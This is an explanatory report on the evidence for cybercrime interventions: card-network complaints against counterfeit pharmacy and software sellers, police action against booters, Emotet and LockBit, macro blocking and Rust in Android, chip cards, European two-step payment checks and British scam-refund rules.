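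Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. It classed online drug sales as high risk and required banks that signed up new high-risk shops to have $100 million in equity capital. Its examples of forbidden transactions included the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeits. It also raised its fines, which grew with each round of violations, and a bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to serve shops. A pharmacy program manager quoted by Krebs on Security said that fines of $25,000 for every domain selling brands such as Viagra began "raining down" that November, and that banks passed them on to the shops when they could.

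To gather evidence, a brand owner would use a Visa card to buy a copy of its own product from a shop. The purchase cost a few tens of dollars, and the payment record identified the shop's bank. The brand owner then complained to Visa, which told the bank to deal with the shop or face a fine. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, announced a shared system for such complaints in September 2011.

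Levchenko and colleagues had expected sellers to find new banks faster than direct pressure could work on their existing ones. They had suggested instead that American card issuers refuse payments to the suspect banks, as issuers already did for some online gambling. But complaints backed by Visa's fines worked faster than they had expected. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

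### What happened to the accounts

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. Whenever a shop's bank account went out of use, they checked what happened on their next attempted order from the same program. This let them compare 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not.

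| Accounts that went out of use | Number | Next payment at the same bank | Next payment at another bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, after a complaint | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| All, no complaint | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
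| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |

Programs usually lost their bank after a complaint. The totals show less clearly that complaints drove programs out of business, because 21 percent of accounts with complaints were followed by no further successful purchase, compared with 18 percent of accounts without complaints. That difference is small because it combines software shops, where the share was higher after a complaint (38 percent against 18 percent), with pharmacies, where it was lower (13 percent against 18 percent).

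The 38 percent is only six accounts out of 16, and the pharmacies' 13 percent is four out of 32, so chance could account for either gap. The comparison also counts accounts instead of programs, so a program that loses three accounts in a row and then closes appears twice as a move and once as a closure. By this measure, even a campaign that shut down every program would score well below 100 percent. Some sellers had also learned to recognize the researchers' orders, so a refusal did not always mean a shop had stopped selling.

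The fate of the software programs themselves is better evidence. At first almost all their payments went through four banks. In November 2011 a major software maker began complaining about every program's accounts, and then about each new account as it appeared. Sellers tried eleven other banks, but a bank that accepted one of them could expect a complaint almost immediately, so even banks that specialized in risky trades had no reason to take the business. One program, OEMPay, told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for this kind of software), and a week later that all the programs had closed.

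That was a slight exaggeration. Two programs survived by dropping the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner could complain that a shop was infringing the brand, so the programs kept selling other companies' software through the same banks.

Luck also helped, because an unrelated banking crisis hit one of the four original banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, in the same month. That would have left some sellers unable to take payments for a while, but it doesn't explain why their new accounts kept failing.

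Pharmacies had more money and more experience with banks, and the complaints against them were less thorough. PharmCash, a modest-sized program, had accounts at one bank in Mauritius and one in Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Both accounts were gone within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. After another round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China. Each move took time and probably cost the program its withheld revenue.

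A program without working payments also lost its best spammers, who could easily switch to a competitor. Savage estimated that the top tenth of spammers brought in 75 to 85 percent of revenue. He wrote that fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled.

The researchers were not entirely detached observers, since they had submitted their test purchases to the anti-counterfeiting coalition, as they told Krebs on Security. They also used only Visa cards, and did not measure how many pills or software programs people bought before and after. Their results show that complaints closed accounts and, when one company pursued them relentlessly, put most of a trade out of business, but not how much money the surviving pharmacies lost.

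### How the sellers adapted

The complaints depended on test purchases, so sellers tried to keep undercover buyers out. Over the two years, fourteen pharmacy programs held orders until they had phoned the customer to confirm the details. RxPayouts and 33Drugs asked for scans of the buyer's driver's license and card. Club-first began asking new customers for a prescription, as lawful pharmacies do.

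These checks put off real customers too. One RxPayouts affiliate complained that sales to new customers had dropped to zero because people canceled when asked for photo identification. Another said that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. These are forum complaints, but the affiliates were losing commissions and had little reason to invent the problem. By October 2012 Savage described RxPayouts as "basically shut down." Other programs served only existing customers to avoid test purchases. Repeat orders can make up 30 percent of a pharmacy's sales, so such a program would give up about 70 percent of its business.

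Some pharmacies stopped selling Viagra by name and offered its active ingredient, sildenafil, hoping that brand owners could no longer complain. American customers may not have recognized the word. Others hid what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of shop, and in 2010 almost 90 percent of the pharmacies' payments had the correct code. After Visa singled out the codes for drug sales, sellers began to label their payments as cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months of the study close to 70 percent had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

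A false code can keep an account open longer by hiding it from the bank, but it also makes the account easier to close once someone finds out. The bank can act on a false code no matter who reports it, whereas a brand owner has to show that the shop is infringing its rights.

Sellers also tried replacing cards with Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, and by all accounts did badly. Savage wrote that sales typically fell by a factor of ten because American customers would not use unfamiliar payment methods. He made an exception for frightened or desperate buyers, such as victims of ransomware (malware that locks a computer's files until the owner pays) and people looking for oxycodone. Cutting off cards therefore works best against businesses that depend on casual customers.

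### Did the effect last?

Most of the later evidence comes from other trades. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, tried a similar approach against "booters", websites that knock a victim offline for a fee, usually by flooding their connection with traffic. Most customers paid through PayPal. In 2014 the researchers began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to about three. Of the 23 booters they followed, seven shut down, and most of the rest switched to other payment methods, such as Bitcoin.

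Switching to Bitcoin seems to have lost booters many paying customers. At two booters that took PayPal, 15 and 23 percent of registered users bought a subscription, compared with fewer than 2 percent at Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin. Lizard Stresser had also been in the news, so many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity, but in 42 of its 225 support requests, users asked to pay by PayPal.

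PayPal closed more booter accounts in 2017. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that the sites' revenue fell significantly and that they moved to cryptocurrency. Across nearly a decade of action against booters, including police operations, it found that activity often dropped considerably but soon recovered as customers switched to other booters. Paying in cryptocurrency has become easier since Savage's estimate, so losing card payments probably costs sellers less than it did in 2012.

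Card payments for counterfeit goods also continued. Luxury brands hired Damon McCoy, the lead researcher on the 2012 study, to trace the banks behind shops that sold copies of their products. He made more than 300 purchases with Visa cards, and 97 percent led to three large Chinese banks, according to WUSF's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016). When the brands complained, Visa complained to the banks, which closed the accounts. The shops then reopened, often at the same web address and with the same bank.

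Payments were about as concentrated as in 2010, but at different banks. Visa was still issuing fines, which ranged from $5,000 to $200,000 for repeat offenders. One of the three banks was the Bank of China, which is among the largest in the world, so a $200,000 fine means very little to it. McCoy pointed out that these banks did a great deal of legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market, so Visa could not push them too hard. It could threaten a small bank in Azerbaijan without losing much business. Clayton and colleagues make a similar point about choke points in general: even where an intervention could work, the firms able to carry it out may not have enough reason to do so.

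Sellers also began to hire specialists. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes a group of companies, which McCoy calls rogue payment facilitators, that supplied card processing to counterfeit shops. They screened out test purchases with ordinary anti-fraud software and with blacklists of suspected investigators that they shared with one another. In APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, McCoy later said they were also expert at setting up shell companies and opening bank accounts for them. A facilitator that opens accounts in bulk can spread the cost over many shops, which makes it cheaper for each shop to replace an account. McCoy still thought payment accounts were much harder to replace than websites or domains.

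The problem persists. LegitScript's *Zombie Transaction Launderers* (2023) describes sellers that keep applying after a payment company drops them, sometimes under the same domain name, and that offer to process payments for several criminal networks. LegitScript works for payment companies and has an interest in presenting the threat as serious, but its account fits McCoy's. Governments can also impose legal duties on payment companies. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Enforcement of Operation Chokepoint-Related Businesses*, Smith (2018) told Congress that the FTC had taken legal action against processors that helped fraudsters collect money.

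Visa still accepts complaints from brand owners, but the current procedure in its *Report Brand Abuse* would make a campaign like the one in 2011 harder to run. Visa describes its help as voluntary. Before complaining, a brand owner must try to stop the shop directly. The complaint must include the letters the owner sent, and an authorized officer must sign it under penalty of perjury. If neither the shop nor its bank can show a genuine legal dispute, Visa expects the bank to stop processing the shop's Visa payments.

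These steps give lawful shops some protection against losing their accounts through mistaken or malicious complaints. They also warn illegal shops that a complaint is coming, which gives them time to arrange another account. Only owners of intellectual property can use the procedure, so it is not available to people who bought fake pills or people whose faces appear in sexual images from an AI service.

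## Did arrests or safer software do more against malware?

Malware is software written to damage a computer, steal from it or take it over. Police forces have arrested people who write and sell it and seized their servers, while software companies have changed their products to make it harder to run. Most police operations reduced attacks for weeks or months. Some software changes ended a method of attack almost completely, though attackers usually found another one. Ransomware attacks have continued despite both, and in August they hit 1,073 organizations worldwide, the highest monthly figure of the year (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*).

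### Police action against booters

The most careful measurements of police action concern booters, websites that knock a victim offline for a fee. Booters do not always use malware, but outsiders can count their attacks. Many of the attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines, which send a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers run decoys that look like these machines and record the victims.

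In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of these records and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. They modeled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal changes, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. The last column of the table below multiplies the size of each drop by its length.

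| Event | Drop in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of the authors of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
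| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Closing a section of HackForums, a large hacking forum where booters advertised, prevented the most attacks. The forum's owner shut the section after a phone call with an FBI agent, and the closure made booters harder for customers to find.

Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks dropped after two sentencings, but not after the operator of Titanium Stresser, a booter reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, was sentenced to 24 months in 2017. One of the two drops, after the Mirai sentencing, varied widely between countries and overlapped with other disruptions to the market. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

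Collier and colleagues looked for dips first and then for events that could explain them, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. They acknowledge that other causes are possible. They also report that *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found a smaller drop after the FBI's action, perhaps because that study covered only a few months and could not adjust for seasonal changes.

The cheapest intervention was a set of advertisements. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show young people in Britain who searched for booters a warning that the attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. According to *Assessing the Aftermath*, the campaign cost only a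 few thousand pounds, but similar advertisements in other European countries later had mixed results.

The advertisements did not make arrest more likely. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked because many newcomers believed that booters were legal. A conduct rule can fail because people do not know it exists, and a warning shown when they search for a booter fixes that cheaply. Such a warning would do little against a ransomware gang, whose members know they are breaking the law.

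Police tried a larger operation in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 biggest booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* found that 25 of the booters returned, typically within a day, but the new sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent, though some of that drop may have been the usual Christmas dip, and recovered within about six weeks. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, every booter came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed. The operators who were easiest to discourage had probably already left.

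### How often do offenders get caught?

Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that about 3 in 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. Convictions must be rarer, and many victims never report the crime.

An offender's risk of arrest is higher than the risk per attack, because most offenders attack more than once. If each attack carried an independent 0.3 percent chance of arrest, someone who carried out 100 attacks would have a 26 percent chance of being arrested at least once. But the risk varies between offenders. A British teenager who runs a booter from home may well get caught, while a careful criminal in a country that does not extradite its citizens faces almost no risk.

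### Emotet came back and LockBit shrank

Police can also go after the servers, software and money that an offender relies on. Emotet was a botnet that spread through emailed documents, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, agencies from eight countries seized control of its servers. Police arrested two people, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team. German police then used Emotet's servers to send infected computers a program that removed the malware on April 25.

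The Emotet takedown went much further than the McColo disconnection, which left the infected computers untouched. Yet Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, recorded new Emotet emails on November 15, less than ten months later. The operators had rebuilt the network through another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought the operators of the Conti ransomware played a large part in the return. Police had removed Emotet from the computers, but its customers still wanted access to victims and could help its operators rebuild.

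LockBit, the most widely used ransomware in 2023, worked like the pharmacy affiliate programs. A core team maintained the software and a website for publishing stolen files, and affiliates carried out the attacks. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other forces infiltrated LockBit's systems and locked the gang out. The NCA obtained the source code and details of 194 affiliates. Police arrested two people, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and seized over 7,000 decryption keys, according to *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a report by the US intelligence center CTIIC.

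LockBit opened a new site within days, but payments to the gang fell by 79 percent in the second half of 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*, which cites the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. The National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent, and that the gang was padding its new site with old victims and other gangs' attacks. The agency also exposed the gang's leader, who came under sanctions.

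LockBit could replace its servers cheaply, but its reputation among criminals was harder to rebuild. Returning affiliates had to assume that police knew their identities, and victims who paid risked breaking sanctions. The gang still exists, though. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 claimed victims in two consecutive weeks of June 2026, and four to ten a week since early August. The gang's claims are unverified.

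The effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to see. The table combines Chainalysis figures from The Record (a cybersecurity news site) and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $892 million (first estimate $813 million) | 64% |
| 2025 | $820 million (may rise above $900 million) | 28% |

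Chainalysis first reported that ransomware payments fell 35 percent in 2024. Its revised figure is about 29 percent, because it keeps finding more payments after a year ends. Almost all of the fall came in the second half, several months after the LockBit operation. In the first half, payments had been on course for a record. Many criminals switched to other ransomware brands. CTIIC found that use of RansomHub, a rival to LockBit, grew by 66 percent in the second half of the year.

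In 2025 the gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks, but the total amount paid barely changed. If the shares in the table are comparable, the number of payments fell by about a third. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* lists likely reasons why fewer victims paid, including better incident response, regulators who discourage payment, and small new gangs whose faulty software lets victims recover their files for free. Police contributed to the rise of these small gangs by breaking up the large ones, but the companies' own preparation may have mattered more.

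### A firewall that was already on

Software companies can protect all their users at once, including those who never think about security. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread by connecting over the internet to a service that Windows left open, without anyone having to click on anything. Microsoft had released a fix almost four weeks earlier, and Windows XP already included a firewall that could have blocked the worm. But many owners had not installed the fix, and the firewall was off by default.

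In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned the firewall on by default. The firewall refuses connections that the computer did not request, so a worm like Blaster cannot reach the open service even if the flaw is still there. This method of attack became much less useful against home computers, but the firewall's effect is hard to isolate because home routers that also block such connections were becoming common at about the same time. Later worms such as Conficker, which appeared in 2008, did best on office networks, where computers need to accept connections from one another.

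Automatic updates address the other half of the Blaster problem by installing fixes without waiting for the owner. They cannot protect against a flaw before a fix exists, and they do nothing for a device that no longer receives them. *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that millions of computers still had Conficker years after defenders took over its control system, and that many routers remained infected two years after police disrupted the VPNFilter botnet. Fast updates matter more now that AI can help attackers find flaws.

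### What happened when Office blocked macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Businesses use macros to automate spreadsheets, and criminals used them to install malware. For years, Office opened these documents with macros off and showed a button to turn them on, so criminals wrote a message in the document telling the reader to click it.

Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an old type of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would do the same for VBA macros, the common type, in files from the internet. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to many downloaded files. If Office finds this label, it no longer shows the button that let users enable macros with one click. Users who need the macro must take extra steps to unblock it.

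Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that criminals' use of the two types of macro fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint's count of campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly. Over the same period, campaigns using container files (which hold other files) and Windows shortcuts rose by 175 percent, according to The Record. Microsoft began introducing its macro block only in 2022 and briefly suspended it that July after customers complained. Many criminals therefore seem to have switched methods before they had to.

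The new files worked because attackers could use a container to get around the Mark of the Web label, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The victim opened the container and double-clicked a shortcut inside, which ran the attacker's commands. A security firm had demonstrated the trick in 2020. NCSC Ireland (2022), the country's cyber security agency, described Emotet and Qakbot campaigns that used scripts and other files in place of macros, and said the change was almost certainly due to Microsoft's block on the old Excel macros.

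The same thing happened in early 2023, when several gangs began to send malware in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March and credits Microsoft's decision to block dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents. By then criminals were using other formats more, including installer packages and web shortcuts.

The block clearly displaced attacks, but it is uncertain how much it reduced them. Proofpoint counted campaigns, which can reach a handful of people or millions, and did not measure infections. It sells email security, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate the success of a free control. Each change of method took the gangs time, and mail filters can reject disk images and shortcuts with less harm to ordinary business than rejecting every Word document.

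### Why a default works better than advice

Companies had told their employees for years not to enable macros in unexpected documents. Training can make most people careful, but an attacker needs only one careless person. Suppose a gang emails a malicious document to all 200 employees of a company, and each has a 2 percent chance of enabling the macro. If their decisions are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will enable it. If blocking macros by default cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, because few people will work through the extra steps, that chance falls to about 18 percent.

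Attackers can also invent reasons for users to ignore advice, but a missing button is much harder to get around. Defaults also reach people who never see the advice, as the Windows XP firewall did. These people often have the oldest software and nobody to help them. As with car immobilizers, few people go to any trouble to prevent a loss they have never suffered.

### Removing a class of flaw from Android

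Programs written in C or C++ can accidentally read or write outside the memory set aside for them. An attacker who sends carefully chosen data may be able to use such a mistake to take over the program. ThreatDown, a security company, says these memory-safety flaws are usually more severe and more likely to be exploited than other flaws.

Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, rejects code that could misuse memory in many of these ways, and the finished program checks for others as it runs. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and other memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old code in place.

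Memory safety flaws fell from 76 percent to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, according to The Hacker News' *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws is better evidence, because their share can also fall when other flaws become more common. That number fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, a drop of more than three-quarters (The Hacker News, 2025).

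Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. Google fixed it before release, and another protection in Android's memory system would have made it impossible to exploit. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code, so the gap may narrow, though it would have to narrow enormously to change the conclusion.

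Using Rust did not slow Google's programmers down. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe," where programmers can do things the compiler would otherwise forbid, but Google found fewer flaws there than it would expect in C or C++.

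Rust removes the flaw wherever programmers use it, and attackers cannot get around this by switching file types. The macro block closed only one of many ways to persuade a person to run a program. Attackers targeting Android can still turn to other kinds of flaw or to the remaining C and C++ code. These figures count vulnerabilities that Google knew about, not infected phones.

### App stores and signed code

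A phone or computer can also check who supplied a program before running it. In *code signing*, the developer signs the program much as a mail server signs a message with DKIM, and the device checks the signature. An app store also reviews apps before publishing them and can remove them afterwards. It can close the developer's account too, which makes a removed app harder to replace.

Google reported in 2025 that it found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from the wider internet as in apps from its Play store. Google used the figure to argue for identity checks on Android developers outside the store, so it had a reason to favor a large number. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks. But the store's controls probably explain part of such a large difference.

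Malware can carry a valid signature, just as a fraudulent email can pass DMARC. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, carried genuine signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Signatures made with a stolen key can keep fooling people until someone notices the theft and revokes the key's certificate. Malware also gets into official app stores. In 2011 Google removed more than 50 apps containing the DroidDream malware from its Android store.

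Google then deleted those apps remotely from people's phones within days. German police needed about three months after the Emotet takedown to remove the malware from infected computers. An app store that misses a malicious app at first may still remove it much faster than the police can.

### Attackers who log in

Many intruders no longer need to get past these controls because they have a working password. Infostealer malware copies the logins saved on a computer, and criminals sell them in bulk. *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites the security firm Darkweb IQ's finding that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in 2025 payments to people who sell access, under 2 percent of what ransomware gangs took in.

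The price of access fell, but it should have risen if safer software had made break-ins scarce. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access that is often of limited use, so a good route into a large company may still be expensive. Even so, the lower price suggests that getting in is not the main obstacle for most gangs.

Other criminals use the telephone. Coveware's letter *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several groups are calling and emailing senior partners at law firms, whose names and direct numbers are on the firms' websites, and tricking them into giving away access. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of the 100 top American law firms. It sells help with ransomware and admits that its letter relies on fear, but the method it describes exploits no software flaw and would work on a fully updated laptop.

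### What police did that software could not

A safer version of Windows doesn't unlock files that ransomware has already locked. The keys that police took from LockBit could help past victims recover their files, and the Emotet operation cleaned computers whose owners may never have known they were infected. Such cleanup matters because infections can last a long time, as Conficker's did.

Police can also pursue offenders who change methods. When Microsoft blocked macros, the same gangs switched to shortcuts and OneNote files, which an imprisoned member could not have done. The LockBit operation also exposed the people behind the brand and made affiliates less willing to trust it, which no software update could have done. Police can cause that kind of damage without convicting everyone, but they have to get inside the gang's systems, and they have done so with only a few of the many gangs.

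## Do identity checks stop online fraud?

A stolen password lets a criminal into an account because the website checks only that the visitor knows it. Banks, card networks and governments have spent two decades asking for better proof of identity. Four of their measures have clear start dates and published figures: chip cards in the United States, two-step payment checks in Europe, compulsory refunds for scam victims in Britain, and a South Korean law that made people verify their names before posting online. Stronger checks cut fraud that relied on copied cards and stolen details, but did much less against criminals who persuade the real customer to pay. The British refund rule doesn't check identity, but it gave banks a reason to look for payments that customers were tricked into making.

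### What can a check prove?

When a bank texts a code to a phone, it learns that the person logging in controls that phone, or can at least read its messages, but not who the person is. Proof of legal identity matches the person to a name in an official record. Banks do this through know-your-customer checks, and some AI companies now require such checks for access to certain models. Proof of personhood shows that a human is present, ideally one who has not already signed up, without requiring a name. CAPTCHA puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights were an early attempt at this.

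A payment can be fraudulent even when device control, legal identity and personhood are all genuine. A thief with an unlocked phone can pass a device check, a student who rents out a bank account may have opened it with a genuine passport, and a worker who solves puzzles for a spammer is a real person.

### Chip cards and the 2015 liability shift

A magnetic stripe carries the same data at every purchase. Criminals copy that data with hidden readers, a practice known as skimming, and write it onto blank cards that a shop's terminal cannot tell from the originals. A chip contains a secret key that it never sends out. At each purchase the terminal gives the chip the amount and other details, and the chip combines them with the key to produce a code. The customer's bank has a matching key, repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if the two codes are the same. The code changes with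 every purchase, so criminals cannot reuse one they have recorded.

American shops had little reason to buy chip terminals while the banks that issued the cards paid for counterfeits. The card networks changed this by contract. From October 1, 2015, a shop without a chip terminal had to cover the counterfeit loss if the bank had issued a chip card. The bank still paid if both or neither had adopted chips. The Kansas City Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, reports that payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal made up less than 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 and nearly 90 percent of credit and ordinary debit payments in 2022.

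Visa (2019) reported that counterfeit fraud in the first quarter of 2019 was 87 percent lower than in the third quarter of 2015 at shops that had finished upgrading to chip readers, and 62 percent lower across all shops. But online payments do not use the chip, and online fraud grew. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) surveyed the card networks about fraud in the first full year after the shift in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*.

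| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Online and other remote payments | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, but the longer record makes it doubtful that all the prevented in-person fraud moved online. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, calculated that the fraud rate for remote debit payments on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chip cards were common, and by less than 2 cents in the next two years. Americans were also shopping online much more, and the value of these payments grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so remote fraud would have grown even if the fraud rate had stayed the same.

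Other countries did see remote fraud surge after they adopted chips in the 2000s. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to switch to remote fraud, partly because in-person fraud remained easy. Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, so a criminal could copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal would fall back on the stripe. The Kansas City Fed estimates that counterfeit debit fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. In France and Australia the rate was about 0.1 cents. Visa reports better results, but its figures include credit cards and stop in 2019.

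A chip also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen card unless the terminal requires a PIN, and American cards on those networks mostly did not require one. The rate of fraud with lost or stolen cards on those networks almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100. On the debit networks that traditionally use PINs, the rate stayed at 1.6 cents between 2017 and 2021.

The liability shift also changed who lost money. Merchants' fraud losses on in-person signature payments rose sixfold at first, according to another Kansas City Fed study. Banks absorbed 59.8 percent of debit fraud losses in 2011 and 28.3 percent in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* data. Merchants' share grew from 38.3 to 49.9 percent, and cardholders' from under 2 to 21.8 percent. By 2023, remote fraud made up more than half of the losses and counterfeit cards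 17.5 percent.

### Two-step checks in Europe

Since 2020 European payment law has required *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. The customer must supply two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). For remote payments, the approval code must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a criminal who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else. Banks can skip the check for some payments, including small contactless purchases and online payments they judge low risk.

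The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect payment fraud data for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) found that card payments within the area had twice the fraud rate by value in 2024 when they skipped strong authentication. For payments to shops whose banks were outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high.

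The payments were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Banks skip the check when they think a payment is safe, and most unchecked card payments are contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. Both facts should lower the fraud rate for unchecked payments, so the true effect on online card payments is probably larger than the twofold gap. Fraudsters also look for the exemptions. Fraud rates for remote card payments that skipped the check ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 percent of value, depending on the type of payment, compared with 0.033 percent for all card payments.

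Bank transfers with strong authentication, by contrast, had more fraud than transfers without it, largely because the exemptions cover things like moving money between one's own accounts. But criminals also exploit the check by phoning or messaging customers, posing as a bank or a relative, and getting them to approve the payment.

Such manipulation accounted for 65 percent of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74 percent in 2024, when the total rose by 24 percent to €2.5 billion. By these figures, the value of transfers involving manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud stayed near €0.7 billion. The growth in manipulation would explain about nine-tenths of the €602 million rise in all payment fraud in 2024. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on transfers and 38 percent of those on cards, according to the EBA and ECB.

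Some criminals get past identity checks by tricking customers into handing over one-time passcodes. British banks told the trade body UK Finance that victims were doing this, and FF News reports that the passcodes let criminals register digital wallets and spend the victims' money. Once the wallet is registered, the criminal's own phone becomes the trusted device.

### Making British banks pay for scams

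In an *authorised push payment (APP) scam*, the victim is deceived into sending the money. British banks used to refund these victims under a voluntary code that many payment firms had not signed. Since October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required firms to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Firms can refuse to refund customers who were grossly careless and can deduct up to £100 per claim. The requirement does not cover international payments, and it usually does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or between a victim's own accounts.

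The split matters because scammers need accounts to receive the money. They use *mule accounts*, which real people often open in their own names and then lend or sell. In those cases the receiving bank's identity check was accurate when the account opened, and before the new rule the bank had little to lose if the account later received stolen money.

*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared 2023 with the first year of the duty. It used data from 19 firms that handle 95 percent of Britain's instant bank transfers.

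| Scams over the UK's instant transfer system | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for the seasons, Frontier estimates that the value lost fell by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The duty applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence that the duty caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose, those that had received the most scam money relative to their size, improved most. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23 percent. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, but staff also told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds had sped up their work on payment holds, warnings and monitoring of incoming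 money.

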